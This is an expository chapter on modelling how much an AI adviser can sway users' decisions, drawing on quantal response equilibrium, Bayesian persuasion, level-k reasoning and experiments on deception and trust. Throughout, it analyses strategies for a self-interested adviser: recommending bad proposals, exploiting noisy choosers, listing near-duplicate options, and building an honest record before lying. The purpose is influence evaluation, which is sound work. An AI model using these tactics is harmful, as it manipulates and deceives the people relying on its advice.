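An example shows how much β can matter to a measurement of influence. The worked figures in this section are illustrative calculations, not findings. An AI system tries to get a person to comply with a request. Action A raises the utility of complying minus the utility of refusing from −0.2 to +0.2, so complying becomes the better option. Action B, used on a more unwelcome request, raises this difference from −1.0 to −0.2. B changes the difference by twice as much as A, but refusing is still the better option.

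| β | Chance of complying, before and after A | Score of A | Chance of complying, before and after B | Score of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.27, 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.27, 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.01, 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.00, 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Infinite (perfectly rational) | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

At β = 1, B has almost twice the influence of A, but at β = 20, B has almost none. The ranking reverses at about β = 3.2. An evaluator who assumed perfect rationality would judge B harmless, even though at β = 5 it raises the share of people who comply from almost zero to more than a quarter.

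B's score rises and then falls because B works only through people's mistakes. At β = 0, the person complies half the time with or without pressure, so the score is zero. As β increases, people soon stop making the mistake of complying at a gap of −1.0 but still often comply at −0.2, so the difference between the two rates grows. It peaks at 0.31 when β is about 3. Beyond that, people comply less and less often even at −0.2, and the score falls back toward zero.

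For very noisy choosers, the influence score is roughly β/4 times the change in the gap, wherever the gap started. For a perfectly rational person, the score depends only on whether the gap crosses zero. A developer comparing two persuasive systems is therefore measuring how much each one changes the gap if β is low, and how often each one changes which option is better if β is high.

An information measure gives the same reversal. Its score depends on how often the AI acts, but an analyst can remove this dependence by taking the maximum score over all frequencies of acting, which engineers call the channel capacity. For action A, the channel capacity is about 0.007 bits at β = 1, 0.16 bits at β = 5 and 0.87 bits at β = 20. For action B, it is about 0.026, 0.13 and 0.01 bits at the same values of β.

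### Errors or hidden tastes

The Boltzmann formula doesn't specify where the noise comes from. One way to derive the formula is to suppose that the person adds a random amount ε to β times the expected utility of each option and picks the option with the highest total. The person approves if βg is larger than ε for rejecting minus ε for approving. If each ε is drawn independently from a standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of approval is exactly 1/(1 + exp(−βg)).

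The random amounts may be errors, made when the person misjudges the options or loses concentration. They may also be parts of the person's utility that the analyst can't see, as in McFadden's approach. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) shows that the two readings give the same prediction for a single choice. One noisy person behaves, on average, like a large population of perfectly rational people with different tastes.

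At β = 5, action B raises compliance from 1% to 27%, so its influence score is 0.26 whether the noise is interpreted as error or as hidden taste. But the two interpretations imply different effects on people. If the noise is error, B has made everyone more likely to do something that is bad for them. If it is hidden taste, B has made complying the better option for about a quarter of the population.

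The two interpretations also predict different results when the action is repeated. If the AI system applies action B to the same people five times and their errors are independent, 79% will comply at least once. If the differences are stable tastes, the same 27% will comply each time and nobody else will. So an evaluation that tests each person once can't show whether repeating the action would get more people to comply.

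The formula can also be derived by attributing the noise to the effort of choosing carefully. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) note in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that the formula gives the choice probabilities that maximise β times expected utility plus entropy, a measure of how random the choice is. A person who finds careful choice effortful would accept some randomness, but less when more was at stake. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work by the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, who derived the same kind of formula from limited attention.

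Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) prove in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that if the analyst can choose any distribution for the noise, the model can fit any behaviour in any game where the players move simultaneously. This remains true even under fairly strong restrictions on the noise. A good fit would therefore be no evidence that the model was right.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, respond by putting conditions directly on the choice probabilities. The probabilities must change continuously with payoffs, and every option must have a positive probability. Raising an option's payoff must make it more likely to be chosen, and an option with a higher payoff must be more likely to be chosen than one with a lower payoff. The Boltzmann formula satisfies all four conditions and has only one free parameter, so data can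 contradict it. Its exact shape is still an assumption, chosen partly because it is easy to work with.

### Responding to a policy the person knows

Researchers use the Boltzmann formula in several settings that are easy to confuse. In the simplest, the AI fixes its policy, and the person knows that policy, correctly calculates each option's expected utility, and then chooses with noise. Only the person's choice is noisy, and the AI can plan for that noise.

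Wu and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong if the party that moves first plans for a rational person instead. A leader commits to top or bottom, and a follower then picks left or right. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Follower picks left | Follower picks right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader picks top | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader picks bottom | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

Left always gives the follower 0.1 less than right, so a rational follower never picks it, and the leader does best with bottom. But at β = 7.6, a value Wu and colleagues take from earlier experiments, the follower picks left 32% of the time. The leader then averages about −31 from bottom and about 32 from top.

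Noise in a follower's choices also reveals how strong the follower's preferences are. A rational follower's choices show only which option is better, while a noisy follower who picks left almost half the time shows that the two options are close in value. Wu and colleagues prove that a leader with m actions can work out all the differences in the follower's payoffs from the response frequencies to m well-chosen policies. With earlier methods for rational followers, the number of observations needed could grow exponentially with the size of the game. By the same logic, an AI system that can vary its behaviour across many users can learn how strongly they prefer to refuse, and so how much pressure it would take to change their minds.

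### The approval case with noise

In the approval case, a person who believes with probability μ that the proposal is good has a gap of 2μ − 1, and approves with probability

f(μ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2μ − 1))).

With no adviser, μ is 0.3. If the adviser always recommends good proposals and sometimes recommends bad ones, the word "approve" leaves the person with some belief μ above 0.3, and the word "reject" leaves them certain that the proposal is bad. For beliefs to average out to 0.3, the adviser must say "approve" on a share 0.3/μ of occasions. The overall approval rate is then

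f(0) + 0.3 × [f(μ) − f(0)] / μ.

If the adviser recommends fewer bad proposals, each recommendation is more convincing, but recommendations are also rarer. The table gives the best compromise at different values of β, along with the results of two other policies.

| β | Approval with no adviser | Share of bad proposals the best policy recommends | Belief after "approve" | Score of the best policy | Score of the policy designed for a rational person | Score of an honest adviser |
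| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.263 | 0.183 | 0.183 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.497 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Infinite | 0 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.600 | 0.600 if ties go to approval | 0.300 |

The policy designed for a rational person, which recommends 3/7 of bad proposals, does exactly as well as honesty at every finite β. It leaves the person indifferent after each recommendation, so a noisy person approves only half the time. The adviser makes twice as many recommendations as an honest one, but each is worth correspondingly less. An adviser that plans for a noisy person lies less, because it needs to leave the person a margin in favor of approving.

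A person can therefore benefit from noise in their own choices. If the noise is error, a person with β = 5 who faces the best policy for that β gains about 0.13 per proposal on average, while a perfectly rational person who faces the corresponding best policy gains nothing. The advantage disappears when the noise is too great, and at β = 1 the person loses about 0.04 per proposal despite getting better information.

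Noise also removes the jumps that made the rational model hard to believe. At β = 5, an adviser that recommends 42% of bad proposals scores 0.188, and one that recommends 43% scores 0.183. The best policy scores 0.15 if the person's starting belief is 0.49 and 0.12 if it is 0.51. For a perfectly rational person, the corresponding scores were 0.98 and 0.

But framing and repetition still score zero, as they do in the rational model. An analyst could let framing change the person's utilities or β, but would have to estimate the size of the effect from data. The effect could be large. For example, a confusing interface that lowered β from 20 to 1 would raise approval from almost zero to 40% without giving the person any reason to approve.

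### When the rational design survives

Feng and colleagues study the same problem more generally. A sender commits to a rule for what to say about a situation that may be in any of m states, and a receiver chooses between two actions. They compare two ways of organising the messages. A direct scheme uses two messages, which amount to "do it" and "don't". A censorship scheme also uses one message to recommend the action, but it tells the truth about every state in which it doesn't recommend it. (In each scheme, one borderline state may fall partly on either side.)

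If the receiver is perfectly rational, a sender can do equally well with either scheme, since a receiver who is going to refuse anyway doesn't need to know why. With a noisy receiver, the sender can gain by giving the details. For instance, there might be two equally likely kinds of bad proposal, one that leaves the receiver worse off by 0.1 and one that leaves them worse off by 1.9. At β = 5, a receiver who knows only that the proposal is bad expects to lose 1 and approves 0.7% of the time. A receiver who knows which kind it is approves the mild kind 38% of the time and the serious kind almost never, which averages 19%. The sender gets more approvals by telling the truth because a noisy receiver is much more likely to approve a bad proposal when they know the loss is small.

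Feng and colleagues prove that censorship remains optimal at every β if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, as when an adviser wants approval whether or not the proposal is good. This holds for any S-shaped response curve, and the best scheme reveals more information when the receiver is less rational. Direct schemes can fall short of the best scheme by a factor proportional to the number of states. In the approval case there is only one kind of bad proposal, so the direct and censorship schemes coincide.

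They also show that a sender who doesn't know β can always get at least half the best possible payoff by using the censorship scheme that is optimal for a perfectly rational receiver, provided the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state. This scheme leaves the receiver no worse than indifferent when it recommends the action, so the receiver takes the action at least half the time, and no scheme can do better than having the receiver always take it. In the approval case, the scheme's approval rate is 99% of the best possible at β = 1, 79% at β = 5 and 60% at β = 20, and it approaches half of the best possible as β grows further. The scheme designed for perfectly rational people therefore does worst, relative to what is possible, with people who are almost perfectly rational.

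The guarantee applies to the sender's payoff but not to the influence score, which subtracts the approval rate with no adviser. Suppose proposals are good with probability 0.55 and β is 5. The policy designed for a rational person recommends every proposal, so the person approves 62% of the time, as they would with no adviser, and the influence score is 0. The best policy gets 70% approval and an influence score of 0.07, so the rational design achieves almost nine-tenths of the best payoff despite having no influence.

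When the sender's payoff does depend on the state, both kinds of scheme can fall short of the best payoff by a factor proportional to the number of states. Even with only two states, no single scheme achieves a fixed fraction of the best payoff at all values of β. In the example Feng and colleagues use to prove this, the action lowers the receiver's payoff by 1 in the first state and by 2 in the second, and the sender gains only in the second. The sender has to disguise the second state as the first, and the right amount of disguise depends heavily on β. However, this result concerns ratios, and the payoffs themselves can be tiny. At β = 10, even the best scheme in this example earns the sender about a millionth of what it would get if the second state always occurred and the receiver always took the action. A safety evaluator could reasonably ignore influence this small.

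### Quantal response equilibrium

When an adviser can't commit to a policy, it and the person respond to each other. McKelvey and Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium covers this situation. Each party responds noisily to the others and has correct beliefs about how often they make each choice. The resulting choice probabilities are a fixed point, meaning that putting them through everyone's response formulas gives the same probabilities back. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that such a point always exists and that, in the Boltzmann version, it approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero, although some Nash equilibria can't arise this way.

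The adviser speaks before the person acts, so the approval case needs the version of quantal response equilibrium that McKelvey and Palfrey developed for games with a sequence of moves, in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (1998). Each party chooses noisily whenever it has to act, based on its beliefs at that point. This noise gives every message some chance of being sent, so the person can always use Bayes' rule to form a belief after receiving one.

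Noise changes the result in the job-market example, where no worker went to university and the firm could have a rule of rejecting graduates without losing anything. With noise, a few workers go to university by mistake. Hard workers do so more often than lazy ones because they find a degree less burdensome, so the firm does better by hiring graduates. As the noise shrinks, the firm's chance of rejecting a graduate goes to zero.

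In the approval case, quantal response equilibrium gives the adviser an influence score of exactly 0. The adviser receives 1 if the person approves and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff from sending message m is r(m), the person's chance of approving after m. If the adviser's own rationality parameter is β′, it sends m with probability

P(m | state) = exp(β′ × r(m)) / Σ exp(β′ × r(n)),

where n runs over all the messages. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on whether the proposal is good, so the adviser sends each message equally often in both states. By Bayes' rule, the person's belief after any message is still 0.3. They approve at the same rate after every message, and this is the rate at which they would approve with no adviser at all. The difference is therefore 0.

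The argument holds for any β, any β′ and any number of messages. It also holds for noise that follows another curve, provided the adviser's choice probabilities depend only on its expected payoffs. At β = 5, all of the adviser's influence, 0.263, therefore comes from commitment. An analyst who applied the commitment result to an AI system whose users don't know its policy, but have learned to expect self-interested advice, would overstate its influence by 0.263.

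The result also depends on the adviser's indifference to whether the proposal is good. Suppose β and β′ are both 5 and the adviser loses 0.2 whenever it recommends a bad proposal, perhaps because its developer checks some of its recommendations afterwards. In equilibrium, it recommends 73% of good proposals and 50% of bad ones. The person approves 24% of the time when the adviser says "approve" and 4% when it says "reject". The penalty gives the person a reason to listen to the adviser, which raises the influence score from 0 to 0.04.

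This model makes a demanding assumption about beliefs. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) explain in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the beliefs behind each party's decisions must match the noisy choices that result from those decisions. The person in the model may make mistakes when choosing, but never misjudges how often the adviser lies. Someone using an AI system for the first time has had no opportunity to learn how often it lies.

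### Choosing among whole plans

Many decisions that an AI system might influence are made up of steps, such as a month of conversations or a drive across town. Researchers in robotics often apply the Boltzmann formula to the entire sequence of steps:

P(sequence) is proportional to exp(β × total reward of the sequence),

where rewards further in the future usually count for less. The formula is the same as before, but the options are now complete courses of action.

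*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a problem with the Boltzmann model. A person walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is the shortest. If the analyst already knows what the person wants, the model still predicts with high confidence that they will take route B on the fifth day. It treats each departure from the best route as an independent error, so no number of past choices can change the prediction. But people have habits and consistent biases, so this person will probably take route A again.

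Laidlaw and Dragan solve this by applying the formula to policies instead of sequences. The person draws a policy once, with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected total reward), and then keeps to it. Each observed choice changes how likely each policy is, so after four days on route A the model predicts route A. They tested this in *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The new model predicted real players' actions far better than the standard Boltzmann model, and about as well as a model that had learned by imitation from much more human data.

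The choice between the two versions affects how an analyst measuring influence reads a user's history. If a person has followed bad advice four times, the sequence version treats this as bad luck and predicts that they will probably stop, while the policy version treats it as evidence that they tend to follow advice. Like the hidden-taste reading, the policy version assumes that people stay the same from one occasion to the next, but what persists can be a mistake. As Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge, it still assumes that people are usually close to the best policy. Their game had an obvious goal, but an analyst rarely knows a user's goals so well.

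### β needs a unit

Utility enters the formula only through the product β × EU, so doubling all the utilities and halving β leaves every prediction unchanged. A value of β can therefore be interpreted only if the utility scale is known. In the approval case, a β of 5 with payoffs of +1 and −1 describes the same person as a β of 0.05 with payoffs of +100 and −100.

Choice data alone can't separate β from the gap g. A person who complies 27% of the time has a βg of −1, which could mean a gap of −0.2 and a β of 5, or a gap of −1 and a β of 1. In the first case, the person barely minds complying, while in the second, they mind a good deal but choose carelessly. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by taking β as given.

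This problem arises in practice when an analyst borrows a value of β from another study. Wu and colleagues cite estimates of 7.6 and of 4 to 16 from experiments with people, for payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. Payoffs in the approval case run from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide, so the equivalent of 7.6 is 3.8. With β at 3.8, the best committed adviser scores 0.18. An analyst who used 7.6 without converting it would get 0.37, about twice as much influence.

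Converting the scale is also not enough, because it assumes that people choose as carefully when the difference between the worst and best outcomes is a few cents as when it is their life savings. An analyst who compares an AI system's influence on shopping with its influence on medical decisions needs evidence about β in each setting.

### Copies of an option

The Boltzmann formula also depends on how the analyst lists the options. If a person chooses between two equally good options, each gets a probability of 1/2. If the list contains one option once and the other three times, each of the four entries gets 1/4, so the repeated option's share rises to 3/4 even though only the list has changed. The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out this weakness of Luce's rule in 1960.

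Listing an option n times has the same effect in the formula as adding ln(n)/β to its utility, where ln is the natural logarithm. At β = 5, listing it three times is equivalent to adding 0.22. An option that is 0.2 worse than its only rival is chosen 27% of the time if it is listed once and 52% of the time if it is listed three times. On this model, an AI system could gain influence just by offering its favoured option in three versions, and a system that used the model to plan would learn to add near-duplicate options.

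The effect is stronger when the options are whole plans. Suppose a user can close a conversation or continue it, and continuing involves three further choices between two replies. Closing and every way of continuing lead to equally good outcomes. There are eight ways to continue and one way to stop, so the formula applied to complete sequences predicts that the user will continue with probability 8/9. If the analyst instead treats the first step as a choice between two equally good options, the probability is 1/2.

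Bobu and colleagues propose to correct for similarity. For a short list of options, their rule amounts to

P(a) is proportional to exp(β × EU(a)) / Σ s(a, b),

where s(a, b) measures how similar a is to b, from 0 for options with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones, and the sum runs over all the options, including a itself. Three identical copies each have a sum of 3, so each gets a third of its usual weight, and the two original options return to 1/2 each. Partial similarity gives results in between. If the three versions have a similarity of 0.5 to one another, the single option gets 0.40.

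To test the rule, Bobu and colleagues asked people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between two equally long paths, one on the left and one on the right, and 47.5% went left. A second group saw the same two paths and two more on the right. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann formula predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and the corrected rule predicts 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected rule's prediction.

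The second group had only 37 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 57%. The study gives reasonable evidence that the plain formula exaggerates the effect of similar options, but it doesn't show that extra versions have no effect on people.

Correcting for similarity also requires a list of the features that make options similar. Bobu and colleagues' correction still helped in simulations where the robot didn't know all of these features, but they warn that it may not always do so. If people see important differences between options that the analyst treats as the same, their choices can come close to what the plain Boltzmann formula predicts. For example, a person may regard "approve now" and "approve, with a review in a month" as quite different proposals. An analyst who counted them as one would then underestimate how much influence an adviser gained by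 offering the second.

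## Level-k reasoning and what the person believes about the AI

The Boltzmann-rational person in the approval case knew how often the adviser recommended bad proposals, but new users of an AI system have to guess. Level-k models describe people who make such guesses by reasoning only a few steps about the other party.

### Guessing two-thirds of the average

Economists usually introduce level-k reasoning with a game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a whole number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investment to newspaper competitions in which readers won by choosing the faces that other readers would choose.

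A level-0 player doesn't think about the others. In this game, analysts assume that such players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else is level 0 and picks two-thirds of 50, or about 33. A level-2 player assumes that everyone else picks 33, and so picks 22. A level-3 player picks 15. These figures are for large groups, where a player's own number hardly moves the average. As the level rises, the number falls towards 0, the game's Nash equilibrium.

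A level-k player best-responds to opponents they assume are at level k−1. Crawford (2019), in *Deceived while Rational?*, stresses that a player at level 1 or above understands the game and chooses rationally, and is wrong only in their beliefs about others. Level 0 needn't describe any real person and can simply be the naive model of other people that everyone else starts from.

Level-k models assume that a level-2 player thinks everyone else is exactly one step behind, which seems odd. In the cognitive hierarchy model, which the economists Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong published in 2004, each player instead responds to a mix of all the lower levels. A level-2 player who thinks half of the others are level 0 and half are level 1 expects an average of about 42, and picks 28 rather than 22.

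### A wrong belief, not a slip

In quantal response equilibrium, people make errors in their choices, whereas in level-k models they make errors in their beliefs about each other. This difference affects what would reduce an AI system's influence. Cai and Wang (2003) applied both models to the same data in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*.

An adviser in the approval case might recommend every proposal. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 5 who knows this still approves 12% of the time, by mistake. If the payoffs were ten times larger and β stayed the same, this person would almost never approve. A level-1 person who believes the adviser is honest approves every time, whatever the stakes. Telling both people that the adviser recommends everything would stop the level-1 person from approving, but it wouldn't change how often the Boltzmann-rational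 person approves, because they already knew.

### The approval case, level by level

The figures for the approval case are again illustrative calculations. Suppose a level-0 adviser tells the truth and a level-0 person does whatever the adviser says. Each higher level then follows by best response.

| Level | What an adviser at this level says | What a person at this level does | Score against this person of an adviser that always says "approve" |
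| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The truth | Follows the advice | 1 |
| 1 | Always "approve" | Follows the advice, believing it to be true | 1 |
| 2 | Always "approve" | Rejects everything | 0 |
| 3 | Anything, since a level-2 person never approves | Rejects everything | 0 |
| 4 | Anything, since a level-3 person never approves | Depends on what they think a level-3 adviser says | 0 or 1 |

The level-1 person gives the adviser the same score of 1.0 as the fixed response table did. A level-2 person expects the adviser to recommend everything, learns nothing from hearing "approve", and rejects because their belief is still 0.3. (Crawford numbers receivers differently, so the sceptic called level 2 here is level 1 in his lecture.)

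If the adviser is honest, the level-2 person's scepticism leads them to reject good proposals along with bad ones. They miss out on the 0.3 per proposal that they could have gained by following the advice.

More steps of reasoning don't always reduce the adviser's influence. A level-3 adviser believes that nobody will approve, so it has no reason to prefer one message to another. Level-4 people follow its advice, as level-1 people do, if they assume that an adviser with nothing to gain tells the truth, but they ignore it if they assume that such an adviser chooses its message at random.

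Real populations mix levels, so let q be the share of people at level 1 and suppose everyone else is at level 2. An adviser that always says "approve" then has an influence score of q without any commitment, whereas an uncommitted adviser scored 0 under both perfect rationality and quantal response equilibrium. If q is above 0.6, the adviser scores higher than the best committed adviser does against perfectly rational people.

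### How much depends on level 0

Suppose instead that the level-0 adviser chooses its message at random, as level-0 players choose their numbers in the beauty contest. A level-1 person then believes that "approve" carries no information, so they reject and the score is 0. The person reasons the same number of steps as before and faces the same adviser, so the score drops from 1 to 0 only because the analyst made a different assumption about a level-0 adviser that may not exist.

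Cai and Wang give a reason for not using a random level 0 in games of communication. If the sender speaks at random, the receiver does best to ignore the message, and if the receiver ignores it, the sender may as well speak at random. This is an equilibrium, so adding levels changes nothing. Crawford also gives a psychological reason for starting from truthfulness or credulity. He thinks people who hear a message, even from an enemy, first try to understand its literal meaning and only then consider the speaker's motives. This is plausible, but he describes the evidence as limited.

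A person's beliefs may also fall between the two extremes. They may think, as in a cognitive hierarchy, that a share t of advisers tell the truth and the rest always say "approve". They then put the chance that an adviser recommends a bad proposal at 1 − t. As before, following the advice pays only if that chance is below 3/7, so t must be above 4/7, or about 0.57. A person who thinks 56% of advisers are honest rejects every proposal, while one who thinks 58% are honest approves every proposal that an adviser recommends. Level-k reasoning has the same sudden jumps as the perfectly rational model because the person still maximises. In a population whose opinions of advisers vary, the jumps average out, and the score is the share of people whose t is above 4/7.

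The person's estimate of t may also be right. If 60% of advisers are honest and nobody can tell which, following their advice earns the person 0.02 per proposal on average, so a perfectly rational person follows it. Each dishonest adviser then gets complete control of that person. Crawford proved a related result in 2003 for a sender and a receiver with opposed interests. Some players in his model reason in levels, and others are "sophisticated", which means they know how common each kind of player is and respond optimally. When sophisticated players are rare, a sophisticated sender can deceive even a sophisticated receiver.

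Crawford's historical example is the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would attack Calais. The Germans defended Calais too heavily, and the Allies landed in Normandy. Crawford contrasts this with an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, in which the general Kongming lights campfires along the road where he is waiting in ambush. His enemy Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses that road and is caught. Crawford suggests that Cao Cao was reasoning at level 2 and Kongming at level 3. Kongming's signal was true and worked only because Cao Cao expected a lie. An evaluator who counted false statements would therefore have missed the deception.

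### Receivers who trust too much

Cai and Wang tested how far people believe a sender whose interests differ from theirs. In each round, a computer drew a secret number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it to the sender, who reported a number to the receiver. The receiver chose an action from 1 to 9 and earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most if the action exceeded the secret number by d, an amount both players knew. The participants were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, and no two were paired more than once.

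When d was 4, the correlation between messages and actions was 0.542 over 580 rounds, although equilibrium theory predicted that messages would carry no information and that receivers would always choose 5. Receivers averaged 65.84 points, less than the 71.59 they could have expected by ignoring every message. Senders averaged 36.89 points, more than the predicted 29.46.

Some trust was justified, since senders were also more truthful than the theory predicted. After the message "9", which senders used in more than half the rounds, the secret number averaged 5.96 rather than 5, but receivers' actions averaged 6.61. Their average action was also higher than the average secret number after the messages "3", "5" and "7", so they didn't discount enough for the sender's interest in exaggerating.

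Receivers didn't improve with practice. In a session of 31 rounds with d fixed at 4, they averaged 67.76 points in the first five rounds and 61.60 in the last six. They saw the secret number after every round, so they had many chances to learn how often senders exaggerated.

Cai and Wang also checked whether receivers were deferring to the sender as an expert. In one session, the sender's information was a random number 10% of the time, and receivers trusted the messages about as much as before. They conclude that deference to experts plays little part. This seems too strong, because a sender whose information is right 90% of the time still knows much more than the receiver. The result also leaves open whether people would defer more to an AI system with a reputation for expertise.

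Level-k reasoning explains these results fairly well. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed them. Other senders exaggerated by exactly d, and other receivers subtracted d from what they heard. Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of the participants to types like these. But they found that quantal response equilibrium also fitted the communication patterns well, so the choices alone don't show whether receivers had wrong beliefs or chose carelessly. The approval case would separate the two models better, because an uncommitted adviser that wants approval regardless of quality scores 0 under quantal response equilibrium and q under level-k reasoning.

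*Do Liars Believe?* describes an experiment that comes closer to the approval case and also recorded participants' beliefs. A sender learned whether the state was favourable and sent a message to a receiver, who decided whether to invest. In the unfavourable state, 60% of senders sent the favourable message, yet 67% of receivers invested after receiving it. Receivers' stated beliefs helped explain this, because people generally believed that others were telling the truth. Concern for the other player's payoff also helped explain it, but attitudes to risk and receivers' own behaviour as senders did not. The role of beliefs supports the level-k explanation, although the 67% isn't an influence score, which would require subtracting the share of receivers who would invest without any message.

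Researchers can also study the reasoning behind people's choices by tracking their eye movements. Wang, Spezio and Camerer did this in *Pinocchio's Pupil* with senders who had an incentive to exaggerate. The senders looked at the payoffs in a way that fits level-k reasoning. Combining their messages with their eye movements predicted the true state about twice as often as equilibrium theory would. A receiver with this information could have earned 16 to 21% more. Hsieh and Wang (2016) repeated the experiment in Taiwan in *Cheap Talk Games* and again found that messages were more informative than equilibrium allows. But when the same participants played a simpler version with three states instead of five, the results came closer to equilibrium.

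Cai and Wang's receivers met a different sender each time, whereas a user of an AI system meets the same one repeatedly and can check its record. A good record may not protect the user, however. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, studied a game of twenty periods, one of which counted more than the others. Some receivers faced a machine that always told the truth, and others faced a human who wanted them to choose wrongly. After each period, receivers learned whether the sender had lied. Human senders often told the truth until the important period, which made their records identical to an honest machine's, and then lied. They did this much more often than the standard equilibrium theory predicts.

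### Counting the levels

Depth of reasoning is easiest to measure in a game with an obvious starting point. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein devised one such game, the 11–20 money request game. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Asking for 20 is the natural choice for someone who isn't thinking about the other player, so 19 suggests level 1, 18 suggests level 2, and so on. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) uses Arad and Rubinstein's results as a starting point for simulating human players with language models. The table shows the percentage of students who made each request in two versions of the game, and the equilibrium prediction for both.

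| Request | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 or less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Implied level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 9 |
| Original game (108 students) | 6 | 12 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 13 |
| "Cycle" version (72 students) | 13 | 47 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Equilibrium | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In the original game, almost three-quarters of the students chose as a player at levels 1 to 3 would. But an analyst couldn't assume the same levels in the approval case. 18% of the students were at level 0 or 1, where people follow the adviser, and another 20% were at level 4 or above, where the response isn't determined. The predicted influence score would therefore lie between 0.18 and 0.38, depending on how many of that 20% followed the advice. The sender–receiver experiments suggest more trust than that. People who reason two or three steps about a rival's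 request for money may not reason that far about a statement someone makes to them.

Small changes to a game can change the levels of reasoning that players show. The cycle version adds one rule, which also gives the bonus to a player who asks for 20 when the other asks for 11. This rule doesn't change the equilibrium, and a level-1 player would still ask for 19, yet the share of players choosing 19 rose from 12% to 47%.

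Manning and Horton found a similar shift when people recruited online played a version that ran from 1 to 10. They most often chose two below the maximum, whereas Arad and Rubinstein's students most often chose three below. Manning and Horton note that people with fixed levels would play the two games identically. They also found no mechanical way to say what a level-0 player would do across many different games, because the highest number is often not the obvious choice.

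### Playing against language models

People may also reason differently about an AI system than about another person. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played the beauty contest in groups of three for a prize of £3. Each student played once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Nobody learned any results until the end.

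The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. Half of them chose a lower number against the models, while 38% chose a higher one. Much of the change came from students who picked 0. Only 4% did so against people, compared with 15% against the models.

The order of play may account for part of this, because every student played against people first and could have understood the game better by the time they played against the models. In one of the four sessions, this version of the game was also the first the students saw. Without that session, the difference in averages shrinks to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros is somewhat more robust, from 6% to 17%, but with 54 students this is also weak evidence.

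In fact, both models chose 50, the average choice of a level-0 player. Any number below 50 would have beaten them. A student who picked 0, for example, brought the average down to 33 and the target to 22, which is closer to 0 than to 50. The students who expected the models to reason their way to 0 were wrong, but the mistake didn't stop them from winning. Newer models would probably choose lower numbers, and people's expectations have probably changed too.

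Barak and Costa-Gomes asked the eleven students who picked 0 against the models why they did so. Six said the models would be able to work out the answer. Four said they expected the models to cooperate, so that everyone would pick 0 and share the prize. Both beliefs lead to the same number in the beauty contest, but they would lead to opposite results in the approval case. Someone who thinks an AI adviser is a clever player pursuing its own goal will discount what it says, while someone who thinks it is cooperative will believe it. A high opinion of an AI system's reasoning can therefore make people more or less open to its influence, depending on what they think its goal is.

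### Whether depth is a trait

It is hard to treat a person's level as a fixed trait, because the same people choose differently against language models than against each other. Barak and Costa-Gomes also cite an earlier experiment by Marina Agranov and colleagues, in which people picked lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. If a person's level changes with the opponent, a developer can't measure it once and use the result to predict how that person will respond to an AI system.

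One reply is that the model can include this dependence. Suppose each person can manage at most c steps of reasoning and believes their opponent is at level b. They then play at level b + 1 or level c, whichever is lower. In the beauty contest, someone with a limit of 3 who takes other people to be level 0 plays at level 1 against them and picks 33. If they take a language model to be level 2, they play at level 3 against it and pick 15. The difference comes only from the change in b. Someone with a limit of 1 picks 33 against either opponent.

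Barak and Costa-Gomes's experiment partly separates the limits of a person's own reasoning from their beliefs about their opponent. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does, and anyone who doesn't choose it has probably not seen how the game works. Only 16 of the 72 students chose 0 in at least one of the two-player games. Most of the others seem to have been limited by their own reasoning, not by a low opinion of their opponents.

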